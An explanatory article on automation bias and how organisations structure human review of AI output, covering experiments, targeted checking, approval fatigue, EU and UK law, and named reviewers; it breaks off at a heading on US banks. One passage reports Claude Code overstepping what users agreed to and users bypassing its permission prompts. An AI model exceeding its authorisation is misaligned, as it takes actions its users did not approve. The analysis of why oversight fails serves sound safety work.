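# How organisations keep people challenging AI output: named reviewers, escalation and performance measures

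## What automation bias is and why training does not remove it

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, score applications, read medical images or recommend decisions, and have a person check the results. Such checking is a form of human oversight, which means any arrangement in which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. The check works only if the person notices when the system is wrong. Four decades of research, mostly on pilots, plant operators and doctors, give reason to doubt that they will, because people who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it.

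Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer with this bias adds salary costs and a formal sign-off but very little protection against errors. Most organisations try training first, which helps, but not enough. Attention has therefore shifted to the conditions in which reviewers work: who they are, what they see first, whom they can turn to, and what happens to them when they disagree with the system.

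### Two errors, and two things that resemble them

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a driver passes a road closure sign and turns into the closed road because the satellite navigation gave that route. In an omission error, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

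Commission errors arise with systems that recommend, and omission errors with systems that alert. An AI tool that drafts a decision does both jobs, since the draft proposes an outcome and makes whatever it leaves out look unimportant. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) gives examples from government offices. A design fault causes a risk score to leave out a relevant factor, and the official who relies on the score leaves it out too. Or the score is accurate, but the official gives it so much weight that the rest of the file has little effect on the decision, or uses it for a kind of decision it was not designed for.

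Automation bias is closely related to complacency, and researchers disagree about whether the two are separate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treated them as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. A useful practical distinction is that complacency means looking too little, as when a reviewer doesn't open the file, while automation bias shows in the decision. Automation bias can also affect someone who looked, saw evidence against the machine and gave it too little weight. For anyone auditing a review process, a log showing that reviewers opened every document is therefore evidence against complacency only.

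The opposite fault is undue distrust, which researchers call disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, traced it mostly to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one case in a thousand is dangerous and the alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of safe cases. Operators will then see about ten false alarms for each true one, and they will learn to ignore the alarm. Visible errors can also cause distrust. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which participants initially trusted an automated aid, but distrusted even reliable aids after seeing it make mistakes. An explanation of why the aid might err restored their trust, even where the aid didn't deserve it. So a measure that simply makes reviewers reject more output may only replace undue trust with undue distrust.

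### From the cockpit to generative AI

Researchers first described automation bias in cockpit crews in the 1980s, as a decision short-cut. Most researchers still use the 1996 definition by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Their research group also ran some of the clearest early experiments. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes one in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the other half had only the gauges and a map. The experimenters told the first group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students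 without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Studies in this field usually find the same pattern, in which automation helps overall but also introduces mistakes that people working alone would rarely make.

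In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers from aviation, medicine and other fields and called the bias "fairly robust and generic". Those papers dealt with older computer aids. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Health care was the largest field, with 11 studies; others came from finance, national security, public administration and recruitment. The most common measure was agreement with wrong AI recommendations, and the effects were sometimes very large. Romeo and Conti also found that explanations of AI output, which designers often add hoping to make people more critical, tend to make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one study of mammogram reading, heatmaps over the image improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was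 right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong.

Most of those studies concern tools that classify or score. The evidence on generative AI, which writes its answers in prose, is newer but consistent with them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When at least one cited source appeared to support the model's answer, physicians who had been wrong took up correct advice more often than when none did (77% of the time against 34%), but physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice far less often (35% against 92%). The physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, and some may have been swayed by already agreeing with the answer, so the gap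 probably overstates the effect of the citation alone. The finding still matters because generative tools produce fluent answers with plausible references, including when they are wrong.

The bias doesn't appear everywhere. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI erred, and they sometimes failed to adopt a correct suggestion. Kazim and Tomlinson discuss three Dutch studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow it if they believed it came from an algorithm. That study took place shortly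 after a national scandal over an algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities had used to flag childcare benefit claims. In the second study, participants were more likely to follow low scores when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, so they deferred selectively, when the score matched a stereotype.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc plausibly suggest that their Dutch results differ from those in aviation and medicine because their participants had little experience of algorithms that work well. If so, the results are less reassuring than they look, because officials who use a good system every day will gain that experience.

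### Why checking declines

The decline can happen even when reviewers are not lazy. In their first week with a new and accurate system, reviewers compare each output with the evidence, and almost every comparison confirms the output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases with AI assistance. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. At that rate, a reviewer who checks everything performs about 44 checks for each error in the output. If a check takes five minutes, that is more than three and a half hours of work per error. Skipping a check saves five minutes immediately and nearly always causes no harm.

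As a system proves accurate, people trust it more and become more likely to accept its output uncritically, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Romeo and Conti cite. The review also found that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to verify. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that people carry the trust they have learned with one AI system over to the next, which they seldom do with human colleagues. A reviewer may therefore bring to a new tool habits formed with an older and better one.

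Meanwhile, errors have become so rare that reviewers no longer expect them, and people are less likely to spot rare targets than common ones. Reviewers also seldom learn about the errors they miss. When a reviewer approves a wrong output and hears nothing more, the output appears to have been right, which gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next one. Discovering an error can instead lead to disuse, where reviewers rely on the system too little, but a reviewer who has stopped checking discovers few errors.

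Reviewers work faster when they check less, and a manager who sees the faster pace may reasonably treat it as normal and assign more cases. Reviewers then no longer have time to check thoroughly, even if they want to.

This account is partly an inference. The experiments establish the separate steps, but they mostly last a session or two, and the growth of the bias over months of ordinary work is much less well documented. AI assistance also has benefits. In the lung pathology trial, it improved diagnoses more often than it harmed them. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. However, those 12 are a tenth of the 120 cases in which the AI was wrong, and the human reader is there for such cases.

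### A measurement from pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely do this by eye because counting takes too long, and they need the estimate because a genetic test requires enough tumour material to work. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

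The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. A case counted if the expert first put the image on the correct side of the threshold, the AI put it on the wrong side, and the expert's second judgement was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%, which is within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had reported for other medical specialties. The rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right and this error could not occur.

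The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" is the expert's first estimate and "final" is the one made with the AI's help. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Zero means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The average was 0.51, so the experts gave the AI's estimate about as much weight as their own. They moved towards it even when it was worse than theirs, though less far.

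Time pressure had an effect that a simple count of errors would have missed:

| AI-assisted judgements | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The experts made errors equally often with and without the countdown, but their errors were larger with it. Because there were only 19 cases in each condition, the difference in error size tells us little beyond this sample. The increase in reliance is based on all the experts' judgements and is statistically significant.

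Two features of the design make the 7% less reliable. First, every expert worked alone and then with the AI, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Estimates by eye are inconsistent, and some experts would have crossed the 25% threshold on a second attempt anyway, so some of the 38 cases may be ordinary variation. Second, the AI was much less accurate than a system that an organisation would knowingly put into service, with substantial errors on about half of the images. That gave the experts many more chances to go wrong, and perhaps also more reason to be wary. Their average error over all images fell with AI help, but of the 67 times that an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, 38 were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

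Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. Those who had been confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less, but those who felt confident after seeing the AI's answer relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the output is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has checked it.

### What training achieves

Parasuraman and Manzey, whose review is usually cited for pessimism about training, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training can still reduce the bias, as several experiments show, but none of them shows that it removes it.

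Skitka's report describes a direct test of whether training reduces automation bias. The experimenters gave 144 students, working alone or in two-person crews, the same kind of flying task with an imperfect aid. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions against the instruments, and a second group that it must. They told a third group that it must verify and also explained automation bias, its two errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

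Explaining the bias reduced commission errors, but the order to verify, the prompt on the screen and the second crew member had no significant effect. Students who had learned about the bias made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, against 3.84 in the ordinary training group and 3.31 in the group ordered to verify. That is about a third fewer than with ordinary training, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, minutes after a lesson about that mistake. None of the measures made any difference to omission errors.

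Another approach is to let trainees experience failures instead of telling them about them. A 2008 laboratory experiment put 24 people in charge of a simulated process-control plant, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and advised on repairs. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training. The experimenters measured complacency by recording how much of the relevant information participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally looked up too little, and those who made commission errors had been especially complacent. Trainees who had experienced failures checked significantly more than the others, but still not everything they should have.

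In a companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, again with 24 participants, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some trainees to missed alarms and only told the others that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made trainees more watchful towards the alarm and reduced their omission errors, but it changed neither their trust in the aid's diagnoses nor their rate of commission errors. They learned to guard against only the kind of failure they had met. This is discouraging for an organisation whose AI supplier changes the model every few months, because each new version may fail in ways that no trainee has seen.

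Neither general expertise nor general knowledge of AI removes automation bias. Romeo and Conti review an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Wrong AI scores cut the accuracy of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%, and of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI score was wrong. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots even made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than people who knew very little or a lot. A short awareness course may well leave people in that middle group.

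Specific warnings work better. In a study of recruitment decisions, Kupfer and colleagues found that people who knew the AI's recommendations might contain errors put more effort into verifying them. Stressing people's responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect on that effort, so writing that responsibility into a job description may not be enough.

Little is known about how long the effects of training last. Skitka tested her students in the same session in which she taught them, so her results can't show whether the gain lasted into the following month. The mechanism behind the bias suggests that it will fade, because with every uneventful day after the course, people learn that checking finds nothing. Training is not enough to depend on alone, but it is still worth having, especially if it includes real failures of the system in use and covers both missed problems and wrong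 advice.

### Causes in the user, the design and the organisation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels. The first is the user, which covers what the person knows about the system and how far they trust it and themselves. The study's example is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which some drivers treated as if it could drive the car alone. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent out a software update with more prominent alerts, but with no training or certification. The US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

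The second level is technical design, meaning the system's interface and feedback. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off over the Atlantic in 2009, the highly trained crew faced so many warnings that they failed to recognise a stall.

The third level is the organisation, with its procedures, audits, incentives, stated priorities and unwritten habits. Kahn and colleagues compare two branches of the US military that ran similar missile-defence systems under different rules and so formed different habits of trust. They also cite the British Post Office, which relied on a faulty accounting system that involved no AI, while 736 of its sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault, the Post Office preferred to believe that hundreds of its sub-postmasters had stolen money.

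Case studies of disasters can't establish how much each level contributes, and Kahn and colleagues are clear that no organisational policy is fail-safe. But the classification does show where training falls short. Training acts on the user, while most of the steps by which checking declines depend on decisions that management makes: how many outputs reach a reviewer in a day, how long each may take, whether anyone tells reviewers about the errors they missed, and whether a reviewer who objects gets an answer or a reputation for being slow. Even a well-trained reviewer with ten seconds per case can't change those decisions.

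## Deciding which AI outputs people must check

Few organisations have enough reviewers to check everything an AI system produces. Suppose an office decides 300 applications a day for a public benefit towards housing costs. An AI system reads each application and drafts a letter awarding the benefit in full, awarding part of it or refusing it. A reviewer needs ten minutes to open the documents and work out whether the draft follows from them, so checking every draft properly would take 50 hours a day. The office has three reviewers with five usable hours each. In those 15 hours, they can check 90 drafts properly or look at all 300 for three minutes each.

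If an office doesn't choose which letters to check, its reviewers will probably end up spending three minutes on each one, because every letter needs a signature and more keep arriving. Three minutes is long enough to read a letter but too short to compare it with the file. The office can instead decide which outputs need a real check and openly accept that the others won't get one.

### Listing what the system influences

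The letter is the most visible output, but probably not the only one. The system may also rank applications, which affects who waits, or summarise a long file, which affects what the reviewer reads. It may attach a fraud warning that holds up a payment. To find these outputs, someone has to follow a few real applications from arrival to payment. At every point where staff see or act on an AI output, that person records the output and what happens next if nobody steps in.

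Staff also use AI tools in ways nobody planned. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) grew out of the launch of Assist, a generative AI tool for communications staff in more than 200 UK government organisations. The Assist team surveyed and interviewed users and read random samples of their anonymised prompts. Many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so the team could ask whether the tool did those tasks well.

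### Harm, reversibility and detection

For each output on the list, the office asks how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a reviewer could spot it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers a usable scale for the first two questions. The AI company graded actions its coding agent, Claude Code, had taken on users' computers. A 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and a 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how reversibility can determine which actions need a check. Claude Code may read files freely because reading changes nothing, and may edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits later in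 the version history. Most other actions, including web requests and changes outside the folder, go to an automated check first.

A claims office can likewise make good an underpayment the following month. It can't reverse an eviction that followed from a wrongful refusal.

An output can come off the reviewers' list altogether if a reviewer could not detect its errors. Government Communications imagines a hiring manager, Sarah, who must check an AI tool's scores before she shortlists applicants. She reads each score and the reason for it, finds both plausible and changes nothing. If the tool marks down one group of applicants, she cannot see that from any single application. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that for many decisions it may be impossible to establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. Having a reviewer sign off each case does not protect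 against errors of this kind, because they appear only across many cases, for example when an organisation compares AI-assisted decisions with decisions that people made alone.

For the claims office, the sorted list might begin like this:

| AI output | Can the office undo an error? | Can a reviewer see it in the file? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to someone close to eviction | Often not | Yes | Full check before sending |
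| Award slightly too low | Yes, with arrears | Yes, by recalculating | Automatic recalculation and a sample |
| Award too high | Partly, but recovery causes hardship | Yes | Full check above a set amount |
| Fraud warning that delays payment | Partly | Rarely | Test the warnings on many past cases |
| Order of the queue | No, the time has gone | No | Monthly comparison of waiting times |

### A worked procedure: the UK toolkit

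The table is one person's guess until others have challenged it. Government Communications sets out five steps for turning such guesses into a managed list and describes how the Assist team carried out each one.

First, the organisation forms a working group of people with different backgrounds. For Assist, this group included data scientists, developers, behavioural scientists, and specialists in personnel and training. The group then uses prompt questions to list everything that might go wrong, however unlikely. The questions fall into six categories, ranging from quality assurance to over-reliance on technology. One question is whether time pressure is likely to stop people checking outputs, and another is whether managers might cut the team because they overestimate the tool.

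The Assist team's long list had over 100 risks. In the third step, the team held workshops to rank them by likelihood and severity, and kept 33. It recorded these in a risk register, a spreadsheet of risks and the measures against them. The team kept revising the list, demoting risks that hadn't materialised and adding new ones.

The fourth step is to monitor and reduce the risks that remain. Each member of the Assist team took charge of one category. They worked out which risks they could track with data they already had, such as login rates, and which needed new survey questions. They also mapped the risks against the stages of discovering, trying and adopting the tool, to see where a safeguard would help. The fifth step is a regular review. The Assist team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight, separately from its ordinary progress meetings. Members report on their own categories, and the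 team decides whether to collect more information, change something or escalate the matter.

The separate meeting and the named owners are worth copying, since both stop people from writing the register once and filing it away. A claims office would have to adapt the ranking. Assist helps people write, and a bad draft usually goes to several more people. Likelihood and severity alone could give a frequent, recoverable underpayment the same rank as a rare eviction. Government Communications invites users to add their own criteria, and the obvious ones are whether an error can be reversed and whether someone would detect it. A row in the office's register might then read: the draft overlooks a document that arrived late; likelihood unknown; severity high; not reversible after eviction; visible to a reviewer who opens the file; measured by a weekly sample.

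The toolkit describes practice. Government Communications gives no figures on whether the 33 risks became less common, and concedes that a risk's likelihood and impact are hard to judge in advance. The owner of a risk category watches trends across the whole tool, which is a different job from answering for particular decisions.

### Spending the 15 hours

The claims office can now compare its choices. Suppose that 15 of the 300 drafts are wrong each day. A ten-minute check finds 80% of the errors it covers, and a three-minute look finds 30%. Suppose also that the riskiest 80 decisions contain nine of the 15 errors. An office would have to measure all these figures for itself, but they show how the choices differ:

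| Choice | Reviewer hours a day | Errors caught, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Look at all 300 for three minutes each | 15 | 4.5 |
| Check 90 chosen at random | 15 | 3.6 |
| Check the riskiest 80 and a random ten of the rest | 15 | 7.4 |
| Automate part of the check, then check the riskiest 140 and a random ten of the rest | 15 | 9.8 |
| Hire seven more reviewers and check all 300 | 50 | 12 |

If the office checked only the riskiest 90 decisions each day, it would use all its reviewing hours and learn nothing about the other 210. It therefore checks the riskiest 80 and a random ten of the rest. Checking the random sample catches almost no errors, but it tests how well the office has sorted decisions by risk. Over 20 working days, the sample covers 200 decisions. If the reviewers find no errors in them, and would have found any that were there, the error rate in the unchecked group is probably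 below 1.5%, which still allows up to about three wrong letters a day.

The advantage of targeting depends on how well the office can tell which decisions are risky. If its ranking is no better than chance, the result falls to 3.6, which is worse than skimming everything. If the ranking is as good as assumed here, a three-minute skim would have to find about half of all errors to match targeting.

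In the automation row, a simple program is assumed to compare the rent, dates and names in the draft with those in the documents. This cuts the reviewer's time on each decision from ten minutes to six, so reviewers can check 150 decisions in the same hours. The riskiest 140 of these are assumed to contain 12 errors. The danger is omission errors, because reviewers may stop looking at anything the program has passed. Hiring more reviewers catches the most errors but adds 35 hours of skilled work a day, which could cancel much of what the AI saves.

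The office could also let the AI draft only 90 decisions a day. Other staff would then have to write the remaining 210, or the queue would grow. This limit makes most sense at the start, when the office can begin with claims where errors can be seen and corrected, then add others as the sample results come in.

### Approval fatigue

The 30% assumed for a three-minute look may be too high because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. The best recent figures on it concern AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as writing text. Claude Code originally asked for the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its August 2026 post.

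In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The command replaced the real one in a single request partway through each tester's coding session. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results are better evidence of how well people check than a high approval rate is, because if 97 requests in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97.

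Anthropic published these results when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and people guarding their own data might do better. But the test environment can't easily explain the decline within a session, unless the testers who got through the most requests were also the most careless.

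Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans for whole tasks, but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with hundreds of small ones. Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided some of the small questions by bypassing the permission system or telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

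Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, made the same argument in a June 2026 interview with *The Register*, a technology news site. He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He offered no measurements, and Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon profits when customers run agents without a human checkpoint. Amazon's alternative is to give every agent its own identity and narrow permissions, log what it does, and hold its human owner responsible for the results. This approach suits errors that an organisation can correct afterwards, but it does less for an applicant who has already lost a home.

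In the claims office, each reviewer checks 100 letters a day, spending three minutes on each. Targeting the riskiest decisions reduces this to 30. About one in nine of those decisions is wrong, compared with one in 20 overall, so reviewers find errors often enough to have a reason to keep looking.

### Where a person's check adds nothing

Even an attentive reviewer can make the results worse by rejecting drafts that were right. Whether reviewers help on balance depends on how often the AI is wrong (e), their catch rate (c, the share of errors they find) and their false alarm rate (f, the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject):

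net gain per decision = e × c − (1 − e) × f

The first part of the formula counts the errors reviewers correct, and the second counts the errors they introduce. If the claims office checked all 300 drafts, 5% were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those, they would correct 12 decisions a day. They would introduce as many errors as they corrected if they wrongly rejected 4.2% of the correct drafts. If the AI improved until only 2% of drafts were wrong, this break-even point would fall to 1.6%. Among the riskiest 80 decisions, it is about 10%. Targeting therefore makes reviewers more useful even when their skill stays the same. The formula counts all errors equally, so an office that considers a wrongful refusal far worse than a wrongful award should weight them accordingly.

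Experiments also show that the result of combining people and AI depends on which is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

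The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones perform even better relative to people. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. The check blocked the command in 937 cases, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings. At that error rate, even readers who caught 80% of its mistakes would do more harm than good if they rejected more than about 1.9% of its correct answers.

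Anthropic's test used commands that anyone paying attention could recognise as dangerous, and an automated check is well suited to catching these. Real cases are harder, and an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted, usually because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

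Reviewers also differ in how much their checks help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, meaning they rejected or changed what it proposed. The other 10% did better, so an average can hide a few people whose checks are valuable. Government Communications reports that 90% of human overrides of bail algorithms introduced more bias. That figure appears to come from this paper, but the paper's 90% is the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, not the share of overrides that introduced more bias.

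Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information the system lacks. In the claims office, this might come from a landlord's phone call, a document that never reached the file, or an applicant who disputes the facts. If the AI is better at calculating entitlement, having a person repeat the calculation is the wrong safeguard, and reviewers' time is better spent on cases like these.

### What the law requires

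The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. This duty applies to high-risk systems, which include those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the context. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

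Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article sets the share of outputs that people must check or how much time they must have. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

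These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union moved the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act will cover a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The technical standards that should fill in the detail are also late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one had appeared, on quality management.

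Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in this division of duties, because automation bias arises in the deployer's organisation, with its caseloads and habits, but the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of it. Awareness is also a weak requirement, given how little training achieves. They propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

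Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, has long held that token involvement is not enough and that the person must review the decision before it takes effect and be free to change it.

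If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. A UK claims office that properly checks 90 of its 300 decisions and sends out the rest unchecked should therefore treat those 210 as automated and provide these safeguards. It should also send claims that contain medical evidence to a reviewer, unless it has a specific legal basis for automating them. If it instead spends three minutes checking each claim, all 300 decisions may still count as automated, and it may have provided no safeguards for any of them.

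### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do dependably. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the system causes harm, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had no say in its design or purchase. Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan.

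Hembree reports that IBM has described putting humans in the loop as "liability laundering". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also criticise lawmakers who respond to worries about algorithms by adding a person without asking what that person can do. But they conclude instead that the law should regulate the whole arrangement of people and machines, because correcting errors is only one of the jobs a person may have in it. A person may also give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down, or answer for the result. A reviewer who rarely catches an error may still do some of these well.

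Another reply is that most of the evidence against oversight comes from people working in poor conditions. Government Communications accepts that human oversight often fails and says reviewers need relevant expertise, adequate time and the authority to challenge the system. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the pathologists described earlier had plenty of expertise, and removing the time limit made their errors smaller without making them less frequent.

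Which side is right depends largely on what would happen without the reviewers. If an organisation would use the system anyway, even a weak check is an improvement, provided it corrects more decisions than it spoils. If managers approved the system because of the reviewers, a weak check has done damage, and Green is right. A manager can tell which case applies by asking whether the system would still be acceptable if reviewers caught only the errors they have been shown to catch. With targeted checks, the claims office catches 7.4 of its 15 daily errors and sends out the other 7.6, or about 150 wrong decisions in a month of 20 working days. If that is too many, the office should stop using the AI for the claims where most of those errors occur, at least until it can check more of those claims or the system improves.

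## Naming a reviewer for each area of work

Once the claims office has chosen which 90 drafts to check each day, it has to decide who checks them. The easiest arrangement is a shared queue, in which all three reviewers are responsible for all the letters and whoever is free takes the next one. This works well during holidays and busy mornings, but each reviewer can reasonably assume that a colleague will deal with anything that looks odd.

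Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the best-known experiment on it, published by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, students talked over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of students who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. An emergency among strangers is very different from a housing claim, but Skitka's flying experiment is consistent with this finding, since adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors.

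A shared queue also makes repeated errors harder to spot. Suppose the AI misreads one type of tenancy agreement in six of the checked letters each month. If three reviewers share the queue, each will see about two of these errors, correct them and move on. A reviewer who handles all claims involving that type of agreement will see all six, and will probably realise that the system has a fault.

A named reviewer is the person responsible for checking AI output in one defined area of work. There is little direct evidence that naming a reviewer means more errors are caught. In Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment, stressing people's responsibility did not make them verify more. Naming a reviewer probably does little unless the organisation also gives that person what the job requires.

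### What the reviewer needs

Reviewers need to know the area well enough to reach the decision without the AI. In a claims office, they need to know the benefit rules and recognise an eviction notice, but they need to know only a little about machine learning. They also need the original documents, because someone who reads only the AI's summary of a file can't find out what the summary omits.

Reviewers need enough time, which in the claims office means checking no more than 30 letters a day. They need to be independent of anyone who gains when letters go out, such as a team leader with a target for queue length. They also need the authority to change or withhold a letter without asking that team leader first.

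A reviewer needs expertise, time and authority, and having one doesn't make up for lacking another. An expert with three minutes per letter is in much the same position as a novice, and a reviewer who finds an error but can only "raise it for consideration" has not protected the applicant.

Reviewers also need to know what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. When the groups discussed what would have helped, one of their main requests was a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. Workshops like these can't show that clear roles make checking more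 accurate, but they do show that capable people may try to check everything when their role is unclear.

### Effective challenge in US banks

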